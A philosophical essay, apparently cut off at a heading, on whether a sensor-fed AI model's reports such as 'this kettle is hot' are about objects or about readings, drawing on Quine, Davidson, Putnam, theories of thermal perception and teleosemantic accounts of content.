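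Stimulus meanings are private, because no two people share any receptors. The cook's skin, the camera and the sensor in a robot's gripper have no stimulations in common either. At a conference in 1986, Donald Davidson proposed locating the stimulus further out, at the nearest shared cause of the two speakers' behaviour. Quine did not accept this in *Pursuit of Truth*, because he was studying how evidence gets from the senses to scientific theory and found the idea of a shared situation too vague. He kept stimulus meanings private and looked for agreement in conversation. For example, a linguist hears "Gavagai" where they would have said "Rabbit", tries the word on similar occasions, and sees whether the native speakers approve.

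Quine didn't hold the data view, though this may sound like it. For him, stimulation is the speaker's evidence for "there's a rabbit", and the sentence is about the outside world. Bergström quotes his reply that his semantics is "as distal as" Davidson's, since observation sentences "treat of the distal world", and his remark that we aren't aware of our neural intake. In *Between the Proximal and the Distal*, Vilardo (2025) finds externalist steps as early as *Word and Object*, even though Quine's theory of knowledge was internalist.

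Bergström defends a proximal theory of meaning with two examples. In one, a man looks out the window and says "It's raining", but the water comes from someone watering the lawn. His sentence still means that it is raining, whatever caused him to say it. In the other, something such as spectacles makes green things produce the stimulations that red things used to produce, and the wearer calls them red. Bergström thinks it most natural to say that "That's red" still means the same thing and that the wearer is now wrong about the colour of green things.

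These are good objections to the idea that a sentence means whatever caused it on a given occasion. But in both examples the speaker is mistaken, which is possible only if the sentences are about the weather and the green things. If "That's red" were about the wearer's stimulation, it would be true. So even if Bergström is right that stimulation determines what a sentence means, the data view is still wrong about what the sentence is about.

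In *Externalisms*, Davidson considers the theory that a perceptual belief is about its normal cause, and objects that the normal cause could be anything from the stimulation of nerve endings to the Big Bang. A second observer narrows this down. Two creatures that see a cow share the cow, but not their retinal stimulations, their brain activity or even the photons. Davidson calls this three-way relation between two speakers and a common world "triangulation", a term James quotes in *Triangulating Triangulation*. It requires more than a shared cause. Each creature must also observe how the other responds and connect those responses with cows, so that it can notice when the other responds to a fake one. Otherwise the two creatures just have different dispositions, and neither can recognise a mistake.

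### A user, a model and one kettle

Suppose a cook touches a kettle while a model receives a thermal camera's image of it. Heat reaches the cook's skin by conduction and the camera by infrared radiation. The kettle is the nearest cause that the two signals share.

If the cook and the model both work from the same stored thermal image, the nearest cause they share is the image. The same is true when a model learns from labels made by someone who saw only the thermal images, never the objects. This is the best support triangulation offers the data view, but it isn't very strong. According to Bergström, Davidson also said that the relevant cause is the one *salient* to speakers and interpreters. An annotator asked to mark hot pans is thinking about pans, and would change a label if they learned that the bright patch was a reflection.

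Triangulation also requires responses in both directions. The cook can read the model's output, but the model must also receive the cook's "ow" or "no, it's cool" and connect it with the kettle the cook touched. A chat can allow this, but a system that only writes its reports to a log never receives the cook's responses. One exchange isn't enough, because each must learn how the other usually responds before it can recognise an exception.

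The hardest requirement is a grasp of error. Davidson says that a machine can sort shapes and colours much as we do without judging anything. He thinks one outward sign of judgement is a willingness to change one's mind because the change fits better with further observations, and not just because others disagree. If the cook says "no, it's cool" and the model immediately agrees, that is little evidence of judgement. It would be better evidence if the model asked whether the pan was polished, requested a reading from another angle and then withdrew "hot". Even this might not satisfy Davidson, who thinks triangulation is necessary for thought but not sufficient, and doesn't believe anyone can say in non-mental terms what else is needed.

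A model that fails these tests might still use words that refer, if it inherited them from people who pass. But Davidson's triangle helps to explain disagreement, which the data view has difficulty explaining. When the cook touches the shiny kettle and says "it's hot", and the model outputs "it's not hot", they seem to contradict each other. If the model's sentence were about the figure 29, both would be right and there would be no disagreement.

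### Pointing at a gauge

A driver who taps the fuel gauge and says "it's nearly empty" means the tank, not the gauge. In *Ontological Relativity* (1968), Quine called it deferred ostension when we point at the gauge, rather than the fuel, to show that there is fuel. In direct ostension, the word applies to something that includes the point where the line of the finger first meets an opaque surface, whereas in deferred ostension it applies to something else that is suitably connected to what we point at.

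A speaker can look closely at an instrument while talking about something else. The rest of the sentence usually shows which they mean, since "nearly empty" describes a tank, "stuck" describes a needle, and "above the limit" describes a reading. If a gauge in a shop window isn't connected to a tank and its needle is at the top, "it's full" is true of neither a tank nor the needle.

A driver who reads a gauge knows that it is a gauge, but a model may not represent its reading as a reading. The claim that the model refers to the stove by deferring to the engineer is easiest to defend when the prompt contains something like "stove camera: 29 °C", because the model can then use "stove" for the object the engineer meant.

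Quine's own work suggests a more radical defence of the data view, but the defence fails because kettles and readings don't correspond one to one. In *Pursuit of Truth*, he argues that we could reinterpret the name "Tabitha" to refer to the whole cosmos minus the cat, and that no observation could count against the change if we adjusted our other words to match. A defender of the data view might similarly reinterpret "kettle" to refer to readings. But Quine's method requires a one-to-one correlation between the old referents and the new ones. The shiny kettle and the enamelled one give the same reading, and a single kettle gives many readings as it cools. If kettles were readings, "these are two different kettles" would be false whenever both read 29.

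### From "only data" to "only about data"

The most common argument for the data view is that the model has access only to data, so it talks only about data. This assumes that words can be about only what reaches the speaker. But only nerve signals reach a person's brain, and someone who says that a kettle is hot isn't talking about nerve signals, which most people who have called something hot knew nothing about. The assumption also rules out sentences about the future, such as "This will be cool in an hour," because nobody has taken the future reading yet.

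Brown (2025), in *From immediate perception to perceptual belief*, shows that someone can accept that we perceive objects indirectly and still deny that perceptual reports are about the intermediary. Brown defends a "veil of perception", on which we perceive physical objects by perceiving something else, traditionally a mind-dependent sense-datum that represents the object. Brown's opponent, Bermúdez, thinks that we immediately perceive the object's front surface, and that the traditional theory can't explain how "that" refers to a bottle when someone points at it and says "that is a bottle". Brown argues that it can. Despite their disagreement about perception, both assume that "that" refers to the bottle.

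A defender of the data view can answer that people have several senses, can walk round a kettle, and learned "hot" partly by touching things, whereas a model may get only "29". These differences are real and may well mean that some models fail to refer to the kettle. But a model that fails to refer to the kettle doesn't thereby refer to the number. Similarly, someone who says "he's tall" when nobody is in sight hasn't said anything about their own eyesight.

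Sometimes a model's report is about data. Examples are "This reading looks too high" and a label on a patch in Chen and colleagues' "hot" view, where "hot" only means above the background. These reports are about the data because of the topic of the conversation or an engineer's definition, not because the model has access only to the data.

### Brains in vats and simulated speakers

Hilary Putnam described a case in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) in which a speaker's words do seem to lose their usual referents. A computer feeds signals to brains in a vat, giving them experiences of an ordinary world. Putnam supposes that every sentient being has always been in the vat and that the machinery came about by chance, so nobody outside could have given the brains their words. He argues that their word "vat" doesn't refer to real vats. It might refer to vats "in the image", to the electronic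 impulses that cause the brains' experiences, or to the program features responsible for them. If a brain's "kettle" refers to electronic impulses, its reports are about something close to a sensor state.

In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers argues that the words of people who have spent their whole lives in a simulation refer to digital objects, which are real structures inside a computer. On this view, when such a person says "This kettle is hot," the sentence is true if the digital kettle has the digital counterpart of heat.

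But a digital kettle is distinct from a reading of it. A simulator can store the kettle's position, material and temperature, and use them to compute what a simulated camera would receive. The stored kettle stays the same while the camera moves around it or turns away. If the simulator includes reflections, a polished digital kettle at 90 °C can produce a reading of 29 °C, and a simulated speaker who calls the kettle cool will be wrong. So in Chalmers's view, the distal object is inside a computer but is still separate from the speaker's input.

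Training on stored photographs wouldn't put a model in this position. Each photograph came from a real scene, and someone who has seen whales only in photographs can still talk about whales. Even a model that sees only simulated images differs from Putnam's brains if it learned its words from human texts, because Putnam stipulated that the brains have no such link to outside speakers. Su and colleagues' simulated thermal views are also linked to real objects, because they use recorded temperatures. A closer match to Putnam's brains would be a group of programs that learn inside a simulator, without any human language, and develop their own signal for hot items. If that signal refers to anything, it probably refers to digital objects. It is less clear what the signal would refer to after an engineer moved the programs into real robots. Many philosophers think that if a person entered a vat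 last night, their words would keep their old meanings for some time, and the robots' signal might likewise keep its old reference at first.

Putnam also discussed a machine that converses without any sensors. He denied that its word "apple" refers to apples, partly because it would go on talking the same way if apples ceased to exist. This objection doesn't apply to a model with a camera, because the reading normally falls from 29 °C to 20 °C if someone takes away the shiny kettle. The model would give the same report without the kettle only if something else kept the reading the same.

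### The four cases

On the data view, "this object is not hot" is true for the shiny kettle because the reading is 29 °C. If an operator then enters the correct emissivity and room temperature, the reading becomes 90 °C and the same sentence becomes false, even though the water is no hotter. It is more natural to say that the operator corrected an error.

On this view, the two reports in the swapped kettle case have the same content and are about the same figure. This fits the fact that nothing has changed inside the model, but it leaves out the difference between the kettles, which matters to anyone about to pick one up.

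On the data view, "this object is hot" is true when a cool pan reflects heat from the stove, because the sensor reading is high. But if the cook asked whether the pan is safe to touch, that answer is wrong, and the high reading only explains the error.

The data view fits the injected reading best, but a user who learned of the injection would withdraw "this object is hot" rather than defend it as true of the number. They would also have to withdraw "the sensor reads 90", since no sensor measured anything.

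Bergström has a similar example in which someone secretly manipulates his nerve endings so that he believes it is raining. He says this belief is justified but mistaken. He suggests that, other things being equal, a competent speaker is justified in assenting to an observation sentence when their stimulation is of the kind that normally prompts assent. By that standard, "this object is hot" may be a reasonable response to an input of 90. But the standard concerns the evidence for the sentence, and the sentence can still be about an object that isn't there.

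## What human reports of heat are about

One reply to the data view was that people call kettles hot without talking about their own nerves. Heat is an awkward example for that reply, because a steel tap feels colder than a wooden shelf in the same room even when both are the same temperature. Some philosophers conclude that people feel heat entering or leaving their skin, and others conclude that the sense of heat isn't about objects at all. If either is right, a person who says "this is hot" might not be describing the kettle any more than a model is.

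### Warm and cold receptors

*The Philosophy of Temperature Perception* (van Westen, 2023), a doctoral thesis from Antwerp, describes four main kinds of nerve ending that respond to temperature. Two respond to harmful heat and harmful cold, and their activity leads to pain, which for heat normally starts at around 45 °C. The other two, warm receptors and cold receptors, respond to harmless temperatures.

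The skin's temperature receptors all lie beneath its surface, so they respond to the temperature of the tissue around them rather than that of the object a person is touching. At a steady skin temperature, each receptor fires at a steady rate. For a cold receptor, this rate is highest at about 25 °C and falls on either side, so it is the same at 21 °C as at 29 °C. The rate for warm receptors also peaks, but at a higher temperature.

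Receptors also respond to change. When the skin cools, cold receptors fire much faster for a few seconds before they settle at the steady rate for the new temperature. When it warms, they briefly go quiet. Warm receptors do the opposite. A rough formula for a cold receptor is

$$R \approx s(T) - k\,\frac{dT}{dt}$$

where $T$ is the skin's temperature, $s(T)$ is the hump-shaped steady rate and $k$ is a positive number. The object's temperature doesn't appear in the formula. It affects the receptor only by changing $T$.

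### Steel, wood and three bowls of water

Blood keeps the skin at roughly 30 to 36 °C, so a hand loses heat to most things in a room. The rate depends partly on the square root of the product of the material's thermal conductivity and heat capacity, which Gray (2023), in *Thermal Perception and Its Relation to Touch*, calls the contact coefficient. Steel has a much higher coefficient than wood, so it carries heat away quickly, while the surface of wood soon warms up under the hand.

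A textbook formula gives the temperature where two thick bodies meet at the first moment of contact. With $b$ for the contact coefficient, using heat capacity per unit of volume,

$$T_{\text{contact}} = \frac{b_{\text{skin}}\,T_{\text{skin}} + b_{\text{object}}\,T_{\text{object}}}{b_{\text{skin}} + b_{\text{object}}}$$

Typical values of $b$, in SI units, are about 1,200 for skin, 7,700 for stainless steel and 400 for wood. If the skin is at 33 °C and both objects are at 20 °C, the steel cools the skin's surface to about 22 °C and the wood only to about 30 °C. A person who feels a difference is therefore right about their skin and can be wrong only about the tap and the shelf.

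An experiment that John Locke discussed in 1690 varies the temperature of the skin instead of that of the object. In the version that van Westen describes, someone keeps one hand in water at 40 °C and the other in water at 10 °C for several minutes, then puts both into a bowl of water at 27 °C. The water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second because it cools one and warms the other, and receptors respond strongly to both changes.

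Tritsch (1990) found that the effect occurs only over part of the range of temperatures for the last bowl. The range was narrower when people gripped solid objects, and the effect was weaker still when they used only their fingertips. Egeth (1970) had people rest their hands on plates at different temperatures, such as 35 °C and 32 °C, and then on two plates at 40 °C. By analogy with the bowls, the hand from the cooler plate should have felt more heat, but with some temperatures and waiting times the other hand did. The bowl experiment shows that a feeling of warmth depends on the skin's recent history as well as on the water. The feeling can still be a useful guide to the water, since people judge temperatures around 27 °C fairly reliably in ordinary conditions.

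### Akins on "narcissistic" senses

In *Of Sensory Systems and the 'Aboutness' of Mental States*, Akins (1996) opposed what she called the traditional view of the senses. As van Westen describes it, this view assumes that a sensory signal occurs when and only when a particular stimulus is present, that the relations among signals mirror the relations among the things they stand for, and that the senses add nothing and leave nothing out.

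The sense of temperature breaks all three assumptions. It breaks the first because a cold receptor's signal is the same at 21 °C and 29 °C. Parchment (2016), in *Closing the Representational Gap*, illustrates the second failure with a person slowly entering cold water. The same drop in temperature feels different on the feet and on the abdomen because cold receptors are unevenly distributed. The third assumption fails because the burst of firing when the skin cools is an exaggeration.

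Akins calls such senses narcissistic because their signals depend on what matters to the body. Rapid cooling is dangerous, so a strong early response to it is useful even though it doesn't match the actual temperature. She recommends asking what a sense does instead of what it detects, and suggests that many sensory signals may not be about anything in the usual way.

One of Akins's arguments now looks weaker. She objected that to distinguish 21 °C from 29 °C by combining warm and cold signals, the brain would need to know the proportion of warm to cold receptors at each spot, which varies over the body. Van Westen cites a 2020 study of mice by Paricio-Montesinos and colleagues, in which warmth excited one group of nerve fibres and silenced another. That pattern distinguishes warm from cool without the brain having to add up signals, but it doesn't explain how an animal could tell one cool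 temperature from another.

The philosopher Crawford Elder replied to Akins in 1998 that a traditional view can accept her question about what a sense does. On Ruth Millikan's version of the view, a sense exists first of all to start and steer behaviour, such as pulling a hand away. Elder argued that making the steering depend on features of the environment was the only method simple enough for evolution to find and reliable enough to keep. A signal can then serve the body and still be about the world, because the behaviour succeeds only if the world is a certain way.

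This answers the claim that a self-interested signal can't be about anything outside the body, but it leaves open which outside condition the signal is about. Pulling a hand away helps if the object touching it would burn it, and whether an object burns the hand depends on its material as well as its temperature. Elder himself thought the details were probably quite different for temperature than for sight or smell, and that Akins had overlooked this.

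### Gray's Heat Exchange Model

In 2013 Richard Gray proposed that experiences of heat and cold represent a process. On his Heat Exchange Model, an experience of heat represents energy passing into the body, and an experience of cold represents energy passing out of it.

The model fits the structure of thermal experience, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Touch* describes as having a neutral point, with cold getting stronger on one side and warmth on the other. Heat flow has a neutral point too, where no heat passes either way, whereas temperature runs along a single scale. The model also explains why steel feels colder than wood (it takes more heat from the hand) and why a warm object that covers more skin often feels hotter instead of larger. In the bowl experiment, heat leaves one hand and enters the other, so both experiences are accurate.

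In a 2023 paper, Gray argues that thermal perception is a proximal sense, in the sense that it detects what happens at the surface of the body. Touch can reach further, since people can feel bumps at the far end of a walking stick. But someone who holds a metal rod against something hot feels the near end of the rod get hot. Matthew Fulkerson thinks that a blindfolded person who moves a hand near a candle can feel the heat as coming from a particular place. Gray answers that the person feels the strength and direction of the heat reaching the hand, and could work out the place only by assuming how strong the source is.

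He then extends this to objects in the hand:

1. The experience that a distant candle causes represents heat reaching the skin.
2. A hot object in the hand can cause a thermal experience that feels exactly the same.
3. Experiences that feel exactly the same present the same thing to the person who has them.
4. So the thermal experience of a hot object in the hand also represents heat reaching the skin.

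Someone who thinks we feel the heat *of* the object will say that the second premise leaves out the rest of the experience. A person who holds a mug also feels its weight and hardness, and these may make the warmth seem to belong to the mug.

### The case for temperature

Van Westen holds that the thermal sense represents temperatures, whether of the body's core, an area of skin, or an object. For objects, the brain usually has to combine the thermal signal with touch.

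Some evidence against this view also counts against Gray's. If experimenters keep the material and contact area constant, each probe temperature gives one rate of heat flow, so a receptor that can't distinguish two temperatures can't distinguish the corresponding rates of flow either. The neutral point is also a problem for Gray. Air at about 37 °C exchanges almost no heat with the body but feels hot, while a comfortable room takes heat from the body all the time. Gray's model is mainly about objects, but the same receptors respond to both objects and air.

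The two also disagree about why cold receptors slow down after their first burst. Gray thinks this happens because the skin loses less heat once it has cooled to the object's temperature. Van Westen replies that experimenters run water through their probes to hold them at a constant temperature. This answer is incomplete, because the skin can still cool towards the probe's temperature. His better point is that different kinds of nerve fibre slow down at different rates, which a change in heat flow wouldn't explain.

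Van Westen also disputes the example of the metal rod. The rod warms up slowly and stays warm after it leaves the object, so it is a poor tool for exploring heat, just as a bouncy spring would be a poor tool for exploring bumps. A thin nitrile glove works better, and he thinks a person wearing one can feel that a cup is warm. Gray says that wearing such a glove is much like wearing no glove.

Van Westen concedes that Gray has the simpler explanation for large warm objects. For steel, he suggests that the exaggerated cold works as an early warning, since skin that is cooling fast will soon be much colder. He supports this by pointing out that the system's purpose is to keep the body's temperature stable. But to do that, the body has to control the heat it gains and loses, so that purpose fits Gray's model equally well.

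The feelings behind a spoken report may not belong to the system that regulates body temperature. In experiments by Yahiro and colleagues (2017), rats with damage to the brain pathway for telling warm from cool still found the plates at a comfortable temperature. Van Westen doubts that this applies neatly to people, who keep warm in more complicated ways. He also allows that the evidence from the receptors alone suggests the sense doesn't represent any single physical quantity. The evidence doesn't yet settle which account of the experience is right.

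### From the feeling to the sentence

Suppose Gray is right that a cook who touches a pan feels only heat entering their fingers. The cook then says "this pan is hot". On Gray's account, the cook's belief is about the pan, so its content differs from that of the experience. He defines an object's hotness as its higher temperature relative to normal skin, together with its contact coefficient. These properties give the pan its capacity to pass heat to a hand, so feeling the heat justifies the belief. Gray compares finding a heat source by touch to following footprints in snow. Someone who sees only the footprints can still say that a deer came this way, and the sentence is about the deer.

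Akins's view allows the same distinction. She denies that most sensory signals are about things but grants that thoughts are. Van Westen thinks the experience itself can be about the pan. So although they disagree about what people feel, they can all accept that "this pan is hot" is about the pan.

The way people check and withdraw such reports supports this. Someone with both hands in the 27 °C bowl says that the water *feels* warm to one hand and cool to the other, not that it has two temperatures. A person with a fever who says "it's freezing in here" will usually take it back when they see that the room is at 24 °C. Van Westen mentions that parents often test baby formula on the inside of the arm because the arm gives a better estimate of its temperature than the hand. Choosing between body parts in this way would make no sense if the question were only how the skin felt.

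What "hot" means when applied to an object is less clear. Suppose a steel spoon and a wooden spoon have both reached 90 °C in an oven. By the contact formula, the steel one brings skin at 33 °C to about 82 °C and the wooden one to about 47 °C. A cook might say "the steel one's hot, the wooden one's all right". If "hot" means "above 50 °C", the cook is wrong about the wooden spoon. On Gray's definition, the wooden spoon is less hot because it has less capacity to heat a hand. The cook is describing the spoons under either meaning, though Gray's suits a warning about what to pick up and temperature suits a question about whether food has heated through.

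### Skin, contact probe and thermal camera

A contact probe, such as the tip of a kitchen thermometer, responds to its own temperature. Unlike skin, it has no blood supply to keep it warm, so when left against steel or wood at 20 °C, it eventually reaches 20 °C and heat stops flowing. For the first few seconds, its reading still depends on its starting temperature and on the material, as the feeling in skin does. A thermal camera doesn't touch the object, so the object's contact coefficient doesn't affect its reading, but emissivity and reflections do.

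A hand, a camera and a probe can therefore rank the same objects differently. When the cook takes the spoons out of the oven, the steel one feels hotter to the hand than the wooden one. If the steel is polished, a camera shows it as much cooler than the wood, for the same reason that the shiny kettle reads 29 °C. A probe reads about 90 °C on both spoons if it settles before they cool.

| | Skin | Contact probe | Thermal camera |
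|---|---|---|---|
| What it responds to | temperature of the tissue around the receptors, and its rate of change | temperature of its own tip | infrared from the object and its surroundings |
| Effect of the object's material | steel feels colder or hotter than wood | changes how fast the reading settles | polished metal can read far too low or too high |
| Effect of its own earlier temperature | large, as with the bowls | fades as the tip settles | small if the camera corrects for it |
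| What it indicates about location | a place on the body | only where someone put the probe | a position in the image |

Gray's argument that thermal perception is proximal doesn't apply to a thermal camera's images. He contrasts human heat perception with thermal imaging, which lets some animals locate heat sources in a field, much as sight does. A camera's image of a kettle also shows which direction the heat comes from. The argument applies better to a model that receives only the number "29", because that indicates even less about the source than warmth on a blindfolded person's hand does.

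Akins's argument carries over only to some sensors. Evolution shaped the skin to protect a body, but engineers can build a thermometer that meets the traditional view's three assumptions quite closely. A settled contact probe does so over its working range. Engineers can also build sensors that are narcissistic in her sense. For example, a robot's motor might have a sensor that triggers a shutdown well before the motor overheats and exaggerates fast temperature rises to leave time to react. Chen and colleagues' "hot" view, which shows whatever is above the background level, is also not a neutral record of temperature.

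The reflected stove and the injected reading both have human counterparts. A hand held near a cool polished pan can feel heat that the pan reflects from a hob. Menthol makes skin feel cold by activating cold receptors, without cooling anything. If someone with menthol on their fingers picks up a warm mug and says "this mug is cold", they have said something false about the mug. They would accept the correction rather than defend the sentence as a true report about their receptors.

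The reply to the data view therefore holds for heat too. But the person also has a belief about the mug, which skin receptors alone don't supply. Similarly, connecting a thermometer to a language model isn't enough to make the model's sentence refer to a mug. Whether it does depends on what happens to the signal after it leaves the sensor.

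## What makes an internal state stand for the object and not the reading

When a thermal camera sends its readings to a language model, high readings cause a pattern of activity in the network, H, that makes the word "hot" more likely. If H stands for a hot object, we have good reason to think that a report H produces is about that object. We have much less reason to think so if H stands only for a high reading.

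A state's content is what it stands for. Philosophers who study content have mostly written about brains. They try to explain content through causes, probabilities and history, without assuming that any of these already has a meaning.

### Why a simple causal theory fails

The simplest proposal, which Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, is that a state stands for whatever reliably causes it. Garson uses it in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* to introduce the distality problem. Cows reliably cause a certain state in a person's brain, so on this theory the state is about cows. But cow-shaped patterns on the retina cause the same state just as reliably, and the theory doesn't explain why the state would be about the cow instead. Similarly, the hot kettle and the high reading both reliably cause H. Nobody accepts the crude theory, but Garson points out that more careful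 theories have the same problem.

Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, state the problem in terms of probability. They consider a causal chain

$$C_d \to X \to C_p \to B$$

in which $B$ is the occurrence of the state and $X$ is what the state ought to be about. In the kitchen, someone switches the kettle on ($C_d$), the kettle gets hot ($X$), the camera's reading rises ($C_p$) and H occurs ($B$). Each event makes the later ones more likely, and each screens off the events before it from those after it. A theory can handle the distality problem if it can pick out $X$ in such a chain, and not the reading or the flick of the switch.

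One natural measure, the probability that H occurs when the object is hot, can't do this. Because the reading screens off the object,

$$P(B\mid X) = P(B\mid C_p)\,P(C_p\mid X) + P(B\mid \neg C_p)\,P(\neg C_p\mid X)$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of H's probability with a high reading and its probability without one. It can't be greater than $P(B\mid C_p)$, so H is never more likely given a hot object than given a high reading. Suppose H occurs after 99% of high readings and 1% of other readings, and 80% of hot objects give a high reading. H then occurs for only about 79% of hot objects.

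Buckner argues in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* that if people detect cows by their looks, moos and smell, their concept of a cow correlates more reliably with those signs than with cows. A horse in a good cow costume, with recorded moos and some manure, would fool everyone.

### Two sensors and one state

Fred Dretske proposed an answer in 1986, which Garson defends. Suppose an animal can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either is enough to cause the same internal state. Because either can cause it, the state can't be about the sight or the sound in particular, which leaves the snake as the obvious candidate. Dretske conceded that this answer doesn't work for a creature with only one way of detecting something, such as a bacterium that finds north with an internal magnet.

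This might work as follows for a robot with a contact probe and a thermal camera (the numbers are invented). H occurs whenever at least one of the two sensors reads high. Out of every 100 occurrences of H, the probe alone reads high in 30, the camera alone in 40, and both in 30. The object is hot in 98 of the 100.

| Condition | Probability given H |
|---|---|
| The object is hot | 0.98 |
| The camera reads high | 0.70 |
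| The probe reads high | 0.60 |
| The probe or the camera reads high | 1.00 |

The camera misses polished kettles that the probe detects, and the probe can't reach a pan at the back of the stove. Since each sensor detects hot objects that the other misses, H matches the object better than it matches either reading. The two remaining occurrences of H might come from cool pans that reflect a hob. If H means that the object is hot, H is wrong in those two cases, and a theory of content has to allow for such mistakes.

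The last row of the table raises a serious objection. H perfectly matches the condition "the probe or the camera reads high". If the best match determines content, H stands for that sensor condition and is never wrong about it. This is an example of the disjunction problem, which Roche and Sober illustrate with a state that either a dog or a distant fox can cause. If the state means "dog or distant fox", someone who is in it because of a distant fox hasn't mistaken the fox for a dog.

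Roche and Sober examined eight theories that use only causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. Some handled the disjunction problem and some handled the distality problem, but none handled both. A theory that gives H the right content probably needs something besides probabilities.

Dretske appealed to learning to explain why a state stands for the object. Some animals can learn new triggers for a state they already have. For example, a kangaroo rat that knows rattlesnakes by sight and sound may also learn their smell. A list of triggers that is complete today may therefore be incomplete next month, but the state still corresponds to the snake throughout. Similarly, suppose the robot learns to use a microphone that picks up boiling, and afterwards a fifth of the occurrences of H come from the sound alone. The probe or the camera now reads high in only 80% of these occurrences,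 while the object may still be hot in 98%.

A critic can add the microphone to the list and get a perfect match again. Garson answers that the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever the learning process recruits, not to that particular list. This answer seems incomplete, because "one of the recruited signals is present" still describes the sensors. It also matters why the learning process recruited the microphone. If the sound helped the robot avoid burning its gripper, hot objects are part of the explanation. If the sound only tended to accompany high probe readings, the explanation need not go beyond the probe.

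### Giving the state a function

In teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on its function, and its function depends on its history. A trait has the function of doing something if earlier examples of the trait did it and selection kept the trait partly because they did. Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* sets out Karen Neander's version. In her version, a perceptual state means that something with property D is present if and only if the system that produces the state has the function of producing it in response to things with D because they have D.

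Neander's main example is a group of cells in a toad's midbrain that respond when a worm passes. They also respond to a small strip of cardboard moving lengthwise, but not to food with the wrong shape or movement. Neander concludes that the cells represent a small, elongated thing moving lengthwise, not food. By the same test, H responds to heat and not to kettles, because a hot brick in the kettle's place would cause H and a cold kettle wouldn't.

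This test identifies which property the state attributes to the object, but it doesn't explain why the state is about the object at all. Neander accepts that if selection favoured a system for doing one thing by doing another, the system has both functions. A toad detects worms by responding to patterns of light, so responding to worms and responding to those patterns are both functions of its visual system.

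Neander chose between the worm and the light by asking which carries information about the other. The pattern on the retina carries information about the worm, but not vice versa, so the state is about the worm. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argued that her theory still fails to explain why perception is about external objects. One of his objections, which Garson retells, is that her rule can pick out a cause that is too remote. If insects turned red when they ate potassium, and toads evolved to snap at red insects because they needed potassium, the redness would carry information about the potassium. The toad's state would then be about a hidden chemical, although Neander wanted perceptual states to be about surfaces. Similarly, the temperature of a kettle's surface carries information about the water inside.

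Schulte keeps Neander's theory and adds that a constancy mechanism must produce the state. In one of his examples, an object 1 cm high takes up 32° of the toad's visual field when it is very close and 2° when it is further away, and the cells respond in both cases. The object is present every time, although the pattern on the retina varies. Schulte concludes that the toad's visual system has the function of responding to the object rather than to any particular pattern.

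He adds two conditions to choose among the remaining candidates. First, a state represents the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive one. This excludes a long list of retinal patterns joined by "or". Second, if several causes are equally natural, the state represents the most immediate of them, so the toad's state is about a red speck and not about potassium.

### Objections to Schulte's conditions

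Garson thinks that Schulte's argument for constancy mechanisms supports a more general theory, because the argument requires only that many different inputs lead to one state. A snake detector that combines sight with sound meets that requirement, whereas constancy mechanisms, as philosophers usually describe them, work within a single sense. Schulte could reply that he only wanted a theory of sensory perception, but Garson prefers the theory that covers more. The robot example favors Garson's view, since it would be strange if H could be about a kettle when the camera corrects its own readings but not when a camera and a probe make up for each other's gaps.

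Garson accepts the result of the naturalness condition but objects that Schulte adds it just to get that result, whereas Dretske's answer relies on a kind of learning that some animals have. Garson also denies that the potassium example is about distality, since redness and potassium are two properties of one insect. That seems right about the insect, but the pan and the hob in the reflected-stove case are two objects, one earlier in the causal chain, so a theory of distal content does have to choose between them.

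Balthazar raises a different worry. A system may be able to cope with changing conditions but never encounter any while it acquires its function. The same proximal state then accompanies the object every time, and could equally well be the normal cause. For example, if engineers train software on a single polished kettle in a room at 20 °C, the reading is 29 °C every time the kettle is at 90 °C. The training then gives no reason to say that the software detects the heat rather than the reading. To provide a reason, the constancy mechanism has to actually compensate for changing conditions during training.

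Balthazar calls this a minor complaint. The main argument starts from the fact that the light reaching the eye depends on how much light falls on a surface, what proportion the surface reflects, and how much the air lets through. A white object in dim light can send the eye as much light as a grey object in bright light, just as the polished and enamelled kettles can give the same thermal reading. The visual system therefore has to infer several unknowns from one quantity. Balthazar argues that some proximal stimulation is always present when the state occurs, even when conditions vary, so constancy doesn't make the content determinate. Balthazar also argues from the chemistry of colour that naturalness can't rescue Schulte's theory.

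We can construct a similar candidate for heat with software that triggers H when the reading, the material visible in a photograph and the room temperature together satisfy a formula. That combination of inputs is present whenever H occurs, but it is complicated, whereas "above 50 °C" is simple and means the same for steel and enamel. Naturalness therefore seems more useful for temperature than for colour, because surfaces of the same colour can differ greatly in their chemistry. An explanation of why content should favour simple causes would still be useful.

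### A constancy mechanism for heat

Emissivity correction is an artificial constancy mechanism. Under the idealised law from the test cases, the software works backwards from the reading:

$$T_{\text{object}}^4 = \frac{T_{\text{read}}^4-(1-e)\,T_{\text{room}}^4}{e}$$

The polished kettle at 90 °C reads about 21 °C in a 10 °C room, 29 °C in a 20 °C room and 38 °C in a 30 °C room. An enamelled kettle at 90 °C reads about 87 °C in the 20 °C room. If the software has the right emissivity and room temperature, it outputs 90 °C in all four cases. It can get the emissivity from a photograph, as Klingspon and colleagues' system does.

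The software also makes mistakes that are hard to describe without mentioning the object. If it classifies polished steel as enamel, it outputs 30 °C for a kettle at 90 °C. The stove's reflection causes a larger error. The software assumes that the reflected radiation comes from a room at 20 °C, so it attributes the hob's radiation to the pan. It turns the reading of 215 °C into about 570 °C, although the pan is at 20 °C and the hob is only at 227 °C. The software has applied its formula correctly to its input, but we call the output wrong because its function is to give the pan's temperature.

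It is less clear whether the correction counts for a language model that receives only the result. The model's input is always the digits "90", so its H could be only about the software's output, even if that output is about the kettle. But the toad's midbrain cells also receive processed signals, and Neander counts the earlier stages, including the optic nerve, as part of the mechanism that produces the cells' activity. If engineers design or train the camera, the correction and the model to work together, it seems reasonable to treat them as one mechanism too. The case is weaker if someone pastes a corrected figure into a general chatbot, because nothing in the chatbot's training connects H with that camera. Its sentence may still be about the kettle, but because of the user's words.

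If the internal state H has acquired the function of responding to hot objects, an injected reading of 90 still produces H with its usual content. H then misrepresents, because it represents a hot object as present when there is none. This account is more satisfying than one on which H's content changes whenever someone unplugs the camera.

However, Neander's theory gives H the general content "something hot is present", not "kettle A is hot". In the swapped-kettle example, both kettles are at 90 °C and cause the same H with the same content, but "this object" refers to a different kettle each time. Even with a complete solution to the distality problem, the camera's aim, a tracker or the user would still have to determine which particular object the report refers to.

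### The vector grounding problem

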